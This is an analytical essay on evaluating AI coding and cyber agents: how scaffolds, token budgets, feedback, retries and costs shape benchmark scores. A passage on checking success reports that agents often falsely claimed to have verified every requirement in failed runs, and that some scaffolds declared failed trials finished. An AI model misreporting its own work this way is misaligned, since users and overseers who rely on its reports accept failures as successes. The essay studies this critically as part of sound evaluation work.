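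Of the three designs, only a full grid shows how models and scaffolds interact. Zhang and colleagues propose testing at least two models in two scaffolds, with everything else constant, and Liu and Han would add a rerun of each combination. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) argues that leaderboards can separate the effects of models and scaffolds only if some models appear in more than one scaffold on the same benchmark. If each developer submits its model only in its own scaffold, no statistical method can separate the two effects. The drawback of a full grid is that five models in four scaffolds, with one rerun of each combination, take 40 runs of the benchmark instead of five.

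The best-scaffold protocol is the most relevant one for a buyer who can choose any scaffold, but it favors models whose scaffolds received more work. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and less on the others. An evaluator should spend similar effort on each model and, as with any result picked as the best of many, test the chosen scaffold again on new tasks.

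Under all three protocols, readers need to know which scaffold was used. Zhang and colleagues propose a "harness card" that lists the tools, context limits, memory, retry and stopping rules, checks, logs, permissions and computing environment. A product name isn't enough, because popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite. Disclosing these details lets readers see that two scores came from different conditions, though it doesn't make an unfair comparison fair.

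### Realistic for whom?

For ordinary users, a realistic scaffold is the current version of the one they will use, with its usual settings and permissions. If the firm's engineers use Claude Code with access to the company's documents, the firm should test models that way, even if models score higher in another scaffold. Liu and Han kept most of the default settings, which is close to ordinary use, but they had to cut off internet access to stop agents from downloading the answers. This also removed documentation that real users could consult. A developer that tests its model in an elaborate private scaffold may report performance that customers never see.

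A worst-case risk estimate needs a different scaffold, because someone who wants to misuse a model can build a special scaffold, try several and keep the one that works. Evaluators therefore have to work hard at elicitation, using tools suited to the dangerous task. A low score in a standard scaffold is weak evidence of safety. Starace cites a study in which the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet model scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

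Even a strong effort gives only a lower bound on what the model could do, because someone may build a better scaffold after its release. A developer who relies on such a test should leave a margin for this and repeat the test when scaffolds improve. Accidents in everyday use are a separate risk, which should be tested with the ordinary scaffold because its permissions and checks affect whether an agent can, for example, delete a customer's files.

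## How the compute budget changes the score

The firm stopped every run after one million tokens, so agent A's 62% is its score at that budget. Suppose the firm allows ten million tokens per bug and records how many tokens each run has used when it first produces a correct repair. A solves 45 bugs within 300,000 tokens, 62 within one million, 69 within three million and 72 within ten million. These results are points on a capability curve, which shows how a score changes with the compute an agent may use. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the last score is a lower bound on what the agent could do with more compute.

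An evaluator can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs by counting the successes that came before each lower cap. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), on cybersecurity agents, favors this method because every point then comes from the same runs. The method is valid only if the agent would have behaved the same way under a lower cap, which is doubtful if the agent knows its budget. Counting first successes can also overstate the performance of agents that keep working after succeeding. *Done, But Still Working* (2026), which scores the intermediate repairs of coding agents, warns that later changes may help one model and harm another.

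### Longer runs, more runs and feedback

An evaluator with a budget of ten million tokens for a bug can give A one run of ten million (serial scaling) or ten separate runs of one million each (parallel scaling). In a long run, A can build on what it has learned about the code, but it may also persist with a bad idea. With separate runs, A loses that knowledge between runs but gets a fresh start each time.

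The result also depends on whether the agent learns if its answers are correct. In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two protocols in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run. With "oracle" feedback, the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. Without feedback, it learned only that its answer had been saved.

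Under both protocols, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. Someone who uses an agent without an answer key has to pick one answer, so the no-feedback scores are still somewhat optimistic. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a medical benchmark on which models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

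### What the institute's study found

The main experiment tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without, always in the same simple scaffold. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary (context compaction). Earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks brought the study's total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. The newest model was Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

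The table shows how much scores rose between the largest budget that evaluators typically use and the study's budget. The gains are averaged over the six models and both kinds of feedback. They are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which uses its own partial-credit points.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
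| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is the least certain because the study used only 12 public problems. The 11.7-point gain equals an average of 1.4 more problems solved per run, and it varied greatly between models.

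The small gain on Terminal-Bench depends on the starting point. The benchmark limits time, not tokens, and the 7.3 million is McFadyen and colleagues' estimate of how many tokens a model uses in 3.3 hours, the longest limit for any task. The median limit is 15 minutes, so agents normally stop much earlier on most tasks. AISI's later summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from one to ten million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, and that budgets of up to five million improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam by about 22%.

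AISI does not state whether those two figures are relative or in percentage points, but they are probably relative. In the paper, scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 11.9 points over the whole range from 64,000 to five million tokens, so the same runs could not have gained 22 points over part of it. Single runs on Terminal-Bench averaged 66% at the full budget, so a relative gain of 25% there would be about 13 points.

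The cybersecurity results come from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Around 8% of the tasks (about six, if that figure refers to all 71) were solved only with budgets above ten million tokens, and some needed 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so equal gains require more and more tokens.

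On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI argues that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, which it can't do for a medical answer. But the scaffold also ended a run when another model judged three or more consecutive answers to be equivalent. This rule, rather than the ten-million-token limit, ended every HealthBench run without feedback and 99.5% of those with feedback. The flat curve shows that these agents ran out of new answers, and it might look different with a scaffold that let them search medical references.

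Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Allowing further answers after the first raised the success rate by 25.2 points with oracle feedback and 9.3 points without. Agents needed 12 or 13 answers to get most of this gain, so part of it may come from eliminating wrong answers. Feedback also helped on SWE-bench Pro, where the gain was 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, but it had no clear effect on the other three benchmarks.

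### When separate runs work better

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run at the full budget with ten runs that shared that budget, and scored the ten runs by pass@10. For HealthBench, they counted any answer above the median score as a success.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens |
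| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |

On the last three benchmarks, an agent needs many tokens to finish one serious attempt, so splitting a small budget ten ways leaves ten unfinished attempts. Newer models gained less from separate runs, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with one long run.

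The HealthBench gain is probably inflated. A language model graded the answers, and its scores often differed by more than 0.2 from those of two stronger judges, about equally often in each direction. Because pass@10 counts the best of ten attempts, one overly generous grade can make ten failed attempts count as a success. The paper argues that such errors cancel out, which is true for an average but not for pass@10.

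*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) followed four agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program. It measured progress with Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. This progress can be compared with the gain from making more separate attempts. If someone makes n attempts and a rival of equal skill makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first person wins are n to m. Making ten times as many attempts therefore always adds 400 points.

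At first, several agents improved faster than this within a single run, but all four had fallen behind this rate by the largest budgets. On one packing puzzle, the agent Kimi Code fell behind at about 38 million tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore split 100 million tokens into three runs, which scored 264 Elo points above a single long run and 355 above ten short runs, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. The method also beat both a single long run and many short runs on a second benchmark, but it requires measuring the curve for the particular problem first.

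One explanation is that an agent commits to an approach early and then only refines it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found signs of this in agents that train other models. On the hardest benchmark, the agents used about 14 million extra tokens to adjust their original strategy, which led to only one more solved problem. That gain could have been chance.

### Why a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first

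AISI compared the human time for 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. The relationship follows a power law,

tokens = c × (human time)^b

with b between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. With b = 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens.

AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million for each hour of expert time. If every task needed tokens at that rate, a cap of 2.5 million would prevent any agent from finishing tasks that take an expert more than 1 hour 40 minutes. A cap of 50 million would allow tasks of up to about 33 hours.

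AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. This rule does not fit the power law. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so under the power law the number of tokens should rise by a factor of 60^0.7 to 60^1, or 18 to 60. The rule suggests a factor of about 1,000, which would need an exponent of 1.7. From an hour to a 40-hour week, the power law gives a factor of 13 to 40, again far below the rule's 1,000.

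If an hour-long task needs one million tokens, the fitted exponents imply about 17,000 to 57,000 tokens for a one-minute task and 13 to 40 million for a task that takes a working week. The true exponent may be somewhat higher, because the data include only tasks that some agent solved, and the long tasks that need the most tokens are the most likely to be missing. Until AISI publishes the underlying analysis, the rule of thumb is a poor basis for setting a budget.

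Individual tasks and models also differ widely from the trend. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks that take humans eight hours or more on every attempt, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, or at most about 300,000 tokens per human hour. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six under this cap. Its failures on the sixth came from the budget, since it always solved that task once the cap was removed.

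### How the budget changes a trend

Low token caps penalize long tasks, so they also shorten measured time horizons. For the leading models, AISI's 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million.

The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. In May, AISI said it was impossible to calculate horizons without the lower cap because the newest models solved nearly everything. Its later estimates come from a curve fitted with a penalty, which can strongly affect where the curve crosses 80% when there are few failures. The data support a large increase, but the factor of seven is uncertain.

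The budget also affects how fast the horizon seems to grow. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so horizons double about 1.6 times as often. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every 80 days grows by a factor of 24, while one that doubles every 50 days grows by a factor of almost 160.

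The trend is steeper at the larger budget because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks they analyzed and succeeded more consistently on five. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four.

The evidence is weaker that newer models generally gain more from each additional token. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, finds that capability curves shift upward over time and that models can make use of larger budgets, but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. In the AISI study, newer models had much steeper curves on the capture-the-flag tasks, but the link between newer models and steeper curves was weak or absent on three of the other five benchmarks. On the remaining two, with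 six models each, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about one time in seven. These results don't justify applying the 60% figure to other fields.

### How to tell that a curve has flattened

McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = [score at the cap − score at half the cap] / log₁₀ 2

They call a curve flat if its slope is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at ten million tokens, and all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million.

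The test is very sensitive to chance. On a 100-task benchmark, one model's curve under one kind of feedback is based on 500 runs. If only two of those runs first succeed in the second half of the budget, the slope is 0.4 / 0.301, or 1.3 points, and the curve counts as rising. On the 12 FrontierMath problems, a single late success is enough. Evaluators should therefore report a confidence interval for the slope, calculated by resampling tasks.

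A flat stretch in one run is even weaker evidence. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes the progress of research agents as a staircase with long flat steps, and reports that the early part of a single run did not help predict its later gains. Several runs of the same task gave better evidence of where there was room to improve.

Comparisons between budgets need repeated runs too. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one model solved 21 of 30 problems in its first run under the standard limits, then 27 in each of two reruns under the same limits. Its best score under other limits was 28, so comparing that with the first run alone suggested a larger budget effect than the reruns support.

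You can often learn more from why the runs ended than from the slope. Suppose 15 of A's 38 failed runs reached the one-million-token cap and the other 23 ended with a wrong repair. Continuing the 15 unfinished runs could raise A's score to at most 77%. If no runs had reached the cap, raising it would have changed nothing unless the scaffold also asked A to try again. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), 39 of 60 runs with a five-million-token budget ended because the agent declared the task complete. One agent did so with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, after mistaking a workload of millions of items for one of 49.

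AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it plans to set by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve new tasks. Evaluators can free up compute for longer runs by doing fewer runs where the results are already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating a test once its estimate is precise or stable. In trials on public benchmarks, the tool saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs. It does not change the token cap on each run.

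### Which budget to use

AISI's runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so cost alone does not make such budgets unrealistic. A common objection is that hardly anyone gives an agent that many tokens for one task, so the scores don't show what ordinary users would get. This objection is stronger against the feedback and repeated attempts that often come with large budgets, because few users have an answer key. How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the test.

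A test of how dangerous a model could become should use the largest budget that a determined attacker might pay for, and continue until more compute stops raising the score. Attackers may run many attempts in parallel, and oracle feedback is realistic when they can see whether a break-in worked. Brown proposes in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that companies' preparedness frameworks account for realistic high-compute use. Evaluators should also report scores at low budgets, which show what someone with little money could do. If the score is still rising when the evaluators' budget runs out, the result cannot show that the model is safe.

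Evaluators comparing models should give each one the same feedback and the same range of budgets. A single budget is not enough, because one model may lead at one million tokens and another at ten million. Tracking progress over several years requires at least one fixed budget, so AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap even though it understates what the newest models can do. Published scores are often unsuitable for these comparisons because the token limit is undisclosed. McFadyen and colleagues found no stated limit in 42 of the 61 sources they checked, which included system cards, papers and leaderboards.

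A buyer should test at the budget it will use, with no answer key, and count only the agent's final answer. Agent A's performance with ten million tokens matters to the firm only if the firm might raise its one-million-token cap. Raising the cap may not help much. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that doubling the spending cap for the model DeepSeek V4 Flash improved its score by only 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to +6.9.

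## What a success costs

Agent A costs $4 per attempt and agent B costs $1. The cost per success is the total spent on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of tasks solved. Agent A solved 62 bugs in 100 attempts for $400, or $6.45 per success. Agent B solved 58 in 100 attempts for $100, or $1.72 per success. Chance error in the score also makes the cost per success uncertain, so A's score interval of 52% to 72% corresponds to roughly $5.60 to $7.70 per success.

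The firm would pay $300 more for A and get four more repairs, so each additional repair costs $75. That may be less than paying an engineer to do the repair, so A could be the better choice despite B's lower figure. Neither agent beats the other on both cost and success, so both are on the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both.

Some real systems are far from the frontier. Li and colleagues priced all their model-scaffold combinations on the same basis. The table shows three of them on Terminal-Bench 4, with the cost per success calculated from the other two columns.

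| Model and scaffold | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, PI | 60.3% | $4.66 | $7.73 |
| GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek Harness | 52.4% | $19.94 | $38.07 |
| Claude Opus 5, PI | 30.2% | $20.28 | $67.24 |

Astra in PI beats the other two on both measures. Its eight-point lead over Astra in DeepSeek Harness could be luck, since each of the 63 tasks was run only once. The fourfold difference in cost clearly comes from the number of model calls, which was 2,560 in PI and 11,879 in DeepSeek Harness.

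### Retries and the check they need

If the firm let B retry the 42 bugs it failed to repair, and attempts were independent, B would fix 58% of them and reach 82% in total. The cost per success would stay at $1.72, because every attempt would still cost $1 and succeed 58% of the time.

But attempts at the same bug are correlated. Suppose B always repairs 40 of the bugs, never repairs 24, and repairs the other 36 half the time, which also averages 58%. Its 42 failures then include the 24 bugs it never repairs and about 18 of the uncertain ones, so retrying them repairs only nine more. B reaches 67% for $142, or $2.12 per success. A third attempt at the remaining 33 bugs would repair four or five more, at about $7.30 each, and further retries could not take B past 76%.

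With one retry, B would still beat A, repairing 67% of bugs at $1.42 per bug attempted, against 62% at $4. The firm could also pass B's failures on to A, which solved 14 of them. Together they would repair 72 bugs for $268, or $3.72 per repair. Both plans depend on the firm being able to tell which attempts failed.

The firm can check repairs in the benchmark because its engineers had already fixed those bugs and knew what to test. Nobody has written such tests for a new bug. Suppose the firm relies on an automatic reviewer that accepts every correct repair but also 30% of the wrong ones. After one attempt per bug, it has accepted 58 correct repairs and about 13 wrong ones. Retrying the 29 rejected bugs adds about six correct repairs and seven wrong ones, and a third round adds about two correct and four wrong. A benchmark that supplies a perfect check for free would show the added correct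 repairs but not the wrong ones that the reviewer accepts.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues that retrying until an answer passes is less reliable than it seems in coding and reasoning, because software tests and model judges let some wrong solutions through. A stronger model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed check more often, and recommends remeasuring the check's error rates whenever the model changes.

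Adding judges can also make a wrong verdict more likely if they share a blind spot. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a certain wrong answer. The majority of three independent judges accepts it 65% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel almost always does.

An agent's own report is an unreliable way to tell whether a run succeeded. Li and colleagues read all 45 failed Terminal-Bench 4 runs of Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen scaffold. In 35 of them, the agent ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. A user who retried only when the agent reported a problem would have accepted all 35 failures.

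### From simple baselines to published costs

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) made cost a standard topic in agent evaluation. It re-evaluated three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents used elaborate methods, such as debugging their code, exploring alternative solutions or reflecting on their mistakes. The paper compared them with three simple baselines, all based on retries. The first called the model up to five times, stopping once its code passed the example tests. The second did the same while gradually raising the temperature. The third started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

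The baseline that raised the temperature was about as accurate as the best published agent. Two of the published agents cost over 50% more than this baseline, and the third cost over 50 times more. The results therefore gave no evidence that the elaborate methods caused the agents' high scores. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether such methods help on harder problems. The comparison was fair because the published agents also used the example tests. However, a buyer without such tests could not expect the same accuracy from any of these systems.

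In 2025, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, gave the cost per success a formal definition for a single problem:

cost-of-pass = expected cost of one attempt / probability that an attempt succeeds

Agent A's expected cost per repair is $4 for the 42 bugs it always repairs, $8 for the 40 it repairs half the time, and infinite for the 18 it never repairs. The firm's $6.45 is a ratio of totals, so it doesn't show that the agent can't repair some bugs however much the firm spends. Erol and colleagues handle these cases by including a human expert among the options and taking the cheapest option for each problem. The formula assumes that the user recognizes a correct answer and stops paying. Taking the cheapest option also assumes that the user knows in advance which option that is.

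By this measure, which model was cheaper depended on the task. For two-digit addition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about 1/400 as much per correct answer as OpenAI's o1, a larger model that reasons at length before answering. On the AIME mathematics competition, the average cost with a human expert as backup was $15.33 for Llama and $2.85 for o1.

Erol and colleagues also found that majority voting over three or four answers gave no economic benefit on any of their six datasets. Three answers cost three times as much as one, so voting over three lowers the cost of a correct answer only if it more than triples the success rate. A user who can't check answers may still find the extra accuracy worth paying for.

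Cost figures are now easier to find. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports costs with its scores, and the ARC Prize Foundation publishes a cost per task. Dividing the cost per task by the success rate gives the cost per success. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on the first ARC-AGI benchmark. The OpenHands Index, another public leaderboard and a source for *EarlyEval* (2026), records the measured dollar cost of running recent models on five benchmarks.

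### Testing a 40-fold gap between scaffolds

Some published costs count tokens instead of dollars, which makes them harder to compare. Vats and Golev report that the choice of scaffold changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of 40. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds (Goose, OpenHands and OpenCode) on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work, for 300 trials in total. Each trial had a 15-minute limit. Goose and OpenHands also had a 40-turn limit, but OpenCode did not.

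With the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but tokens per solved task differed far more. The token counts include tokens spent on failures. The last column is calculated from the published success rates, token totals and average numbers of turns.

| Scaffold and model | Solved | Tokens per solved task | Turns per trial | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen | 48% | 28,142 | 18.0 | about 750 |
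| Goose, MiniMax | 38% | 36,950 | 25.3 | about 560 |
| OpenHands, Qwen | 50% | 841,201 | 26.0 | about 16,200 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax | 46% | 843,286 | 24.2 | about 16,000 |
| OpenCode, Qwen | 50% | 1,147,740 | 21.7 | about 26,400 |
| OpenCode, MiniMax | 46% | 1,546,977 | 27.5 | about 25,900 |

Goose's figure of 750 tokens per turn, or about 560 English words, looks too low, since scaffolds normally resend the whole history at every turn. Goose also adds a list of the project's files, and Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds the same guide to debugging, testing and other skills. The file list and guide alone would be hard to fit into 750 tokens.

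The scaffolds may therefore be counting different tokens. Goose reports only a combined total for input and output. If that total left out the history resent at each turn, the true figure would be much higher. Suppose Goose's history with Qwen grew by 750 tokens per turn over 18 turns. Resending it each turn would take 750 × (1 + 2 + … + 18), or about 128,000 tokens per trial. That is 267,000 per solved task, so OpenCode would use about four times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, rather than 41 times as many.

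This is only a hypothesis, but someone could check it against the providers' billing records. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause. Their bootstrap intervals for Goose and OpenCode are far apart, so luck doesn't explain the gap, but a difference in how tokens were counted still could.

Even if the 40-fold gap in tokens were correct, it would not mean a 40-fold gap in cost, although Vats and Golev suggest it would, all else being equal. Providers charge less for cached tokens, the repeated part of a prompt that they have already processed. Gundlach and colleagues put the discount at around tenfold. At that rate, if 90% of OpenCode's tokens were cached and the rest were fresh input, its bill would be 19% of the undiscounted price. The token totals for OpenCode and OpenHands may also be too high, because they add cached tokens to prompt tokens, and the prompt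 figure may already include the cached ones.

Vats and Golev also link the gap to turns in which the agent neither edited a file nor ran a new command. OpenCode had about two of these per task and Goose had 0.2 to 0.3. But OpenCode took 22 or more turns per task, so these two can't account for much more than a tenth of its tokens.

The scaffolds also seemed to fail in different ways. OpenHands declared 14 failed trials finished, while Goose and OpenCode declared none. But this classification depends on whether the agent called a finishing command. OpenHands has one, but Goose and OpenCode may not, which could explain their zeros. If the difference is real, it would matter to a buyer, since false claims of success take time to detect.

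Scaffolds can change costs a great deal, but the fourfold difference in dollars that Li and colleagues report for GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of the size of the effect than the 40-fold difference in tokens.

### What a realistic cost includes

Model charges are often a small part of what a success costs. Suppose an engineer costs the firm $60 an hour, takes ten minutes to check each repair, and takes two hours to fix a bug that the agent failed to repair. If the checks are always right, 100 bugs cost:

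| | Agent A | Agent B | Engineer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model charges, failures included | $400 | $100 | $0 |
| Checking every attempt | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Repairing the agent's failures | $4,560 | $5,040 | $12,000 |
| Total | $5,960 | $6,140 | $12,000 |

A is now slightly cheaper than B, although its cost per success was almost four times as high. Its four additional repairs cost $75 each in model charges but save $120 each in engineering time. The difference depends on a four-point lead that could be due to chance. Both agents cost about half as much as the engineer alone, and this would still be true if either score changed by several points.

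Checking an agent's work can be expensive. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), three people spent 86.5 hours evaluating the work of AI agents on one benchmark. That would cost $1,297.50 at the $15 an hour the paper assumes, or $5,190 at the firm's rate of $60 an hour. An agent judged the same work for $30.58, but using it saves money only if its mistakes are rare or harmless.

Set-up costs are spread over all later uses. Kapoor and colleagues used computation in advance to find shorter prompts for a question-answering system, which cut its running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 at similar accuracy. The savings covered the initial cost after about 1,350 tasks. If the firm spends $3,000 connecting an agent to its software, that adds $30 per bug over 100 bugs and $0.30 per bug over 10,000. Waiting matters little if the engineer can do something else during the run, but it matters a lot if a customer's system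 is down.

The savings from caching depend on how people use the system. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of NovelQA, a benchmark that asks all its questions about a novel at once, so a model given the whole book processes it only once. A system that retrieves only the relevant passages costs half as much on this benchmark. If users asked one question at a time and the model had to process the novel again for each, retrieval would cost less than a twentieth as much as using the whole book. The share of input that comes from the cache can also vary between scaffolds. In Li and colleagues' tests, it was 94% to 99% for openJiuwen and 49% to 77% for the other scaffolds.

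### An agent and a human expert on the same task

AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, can be used to compare an agent with a person on a single task. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley argues that a human expert would be cheaper than Claude Mythos Preview. He starts from a run of the older Claude Opus 4.6 that cost about $80 and completed 22 of the 32 steps. He multiplies that cost by five, because Mythos costs five times as much per token, and adds an allowance for the harder final steps, which gives about $880 per run. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so he estimates the cost per success at $2,900 to $3,500. He estimates that a human expert would cost $1,750 to $2,625, for 14 hours at $125 to $190 an hour.

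His conclusion is sensitive to nearly every number he uses. With three successes in ten, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 11% to 60%, so the cost per success could be from about $1,500 to $8,200. The $880 cost per run is a guess. If Mythos had used only as many tokens as the Opus run, a run would have cost $400 and a success about $1,330. Using AISI's estimate of 20 hours for the expert instead of 14 would raise the human cost to between $2,500 and $3,800.

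The comparison also assumes that the expert succeeds every time. It leaves out the risk of detection, because the simulated network had no active monitoring. On a real network, each failed attempt could alert the defenders. The evidence shows that the two costs were of the same order of magnitude in spring 2026, but it doesn't show which was lower.

### Why cost results date quickly

Cost comparisons soon become outdated because newer models reach the same performance for less money. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes a 600-fold fall in the price of input tokens, from $60 per million for GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. This compares a flagship model with a budget one, although the budget model was far more capable.

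The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as their price, and recent models often use more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given level of performance fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 per year. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was a 4.7-fold annual fall, but it was based on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval ranged from a rise of almost 50% to a 32-fold fall. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because better scores required larger models and longer reasoning.

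Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold per year. Its estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead measured how list prices per token changed across the whole market for models of equal capability. These prices fell by about 40% per year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last seven months of that period.

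Zhu's first version also reported a falling price per completed task, but he has withdrawn that result. In the revised version, all the relevant intervals include zero, and the central estimates range from a fall to a rise. The main reason is that each model's token use per task was measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and then applied to every earlier month. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they neither confirm nor refute the 13-fold fall.

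A forecast depends heavily on which estimate is used. If the cost of agent A's performance fell 13-fold in a year, it would drop from $6.45 per success to $0.50. A fivefold fall would bring it to $1.29, and a 40% fall to $3.87. The firm would get most of these savings only by switching models. Zhu found that the price of a model already on sale fell by about 7% per year.

### Reporting costs that others can recompute

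Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the number of input and output tokens along with the dollar cost, so that readers can apply current prices. Agents also need separate counts for fresh and cached input. Suppose an average attempt by B uses the following:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 80,000 | $5.00 | $0.40 |
| Cached input | 400,000 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
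| Output | 20,000 | $20.00 | $0.40 |
| Total | 500,000 | | $1.00 |

If the firm published only the total of 480,000 input tokens, a reader who priced them all as uncached would calculate $2.80 per attempt instead of $1. Gundlach and colleagues had a related problem with SWE-bench Verified, where cached tokens made up a significant part of the cost. They had no record of past cache prices, so they used current ones.

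A usable cost report gives the price list and its date, the provider, the exact model and scaffold versions, and any charges for tools or cache writes. It lists tokens and results for every attempt, including failures and retries, so that readers can calculate the cost of a different retry policy. It also states who or what decided that an attempt had failed. It records waiting and human checking in hours rather than money, because wages differ between buyers as much as token prices do.

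## From benchmark success to useful work

By the firm's own wage figures, agent A could handle 100 bugs for $5,960, against $12,000 for an engineer alone. To expect that saving next year, the firm has to accept four premises that the 62% score cannot support by itself:

1. The bugs in the benchmark resemble the bugs that engineers will give the agent.
2. The tests accept the repairs that the firm would accept, and no others.
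3. The agent behaves in daily use as it did in the test.
4. Engineers who work with the agent gain what it achieves alone.

Shortfalls in these premises multiply. If checking each attempt takes ten minutes and redoing each failed repair takes two hours, the benchmark's 62% success rate implies that an engineer spends 10 + 0.38 × 120, or 56 minutes per bug instead of 120. Suppose next year's reports are vaguer, so that A passes the tests on only 50% of bugs, and the firm accepts only 70% of those repairs. Then only 35% of bugs get a usable repair, and the engineer spends 10 + 0.65 × 120, or 88 minutes per bug. Together, two shortfalls that don't look dramatic halve the expected saving from 64 minutes per bug to 32.

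### Benchmark tasks and real tasks

Software must be able to set up, repeat and grade a benchmark task, and it can't do this for much real work. In his note on time horizons for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that benchmark tasks tend to need less background knowledge than real ones, and to be better defined and less messy. Every task in METR's suite at the time was self-contained, and none involved a multi-turn exchange with a person, but most projects that take people months involve collaboration. Kwa therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone or would need the usual feedback from a manager.

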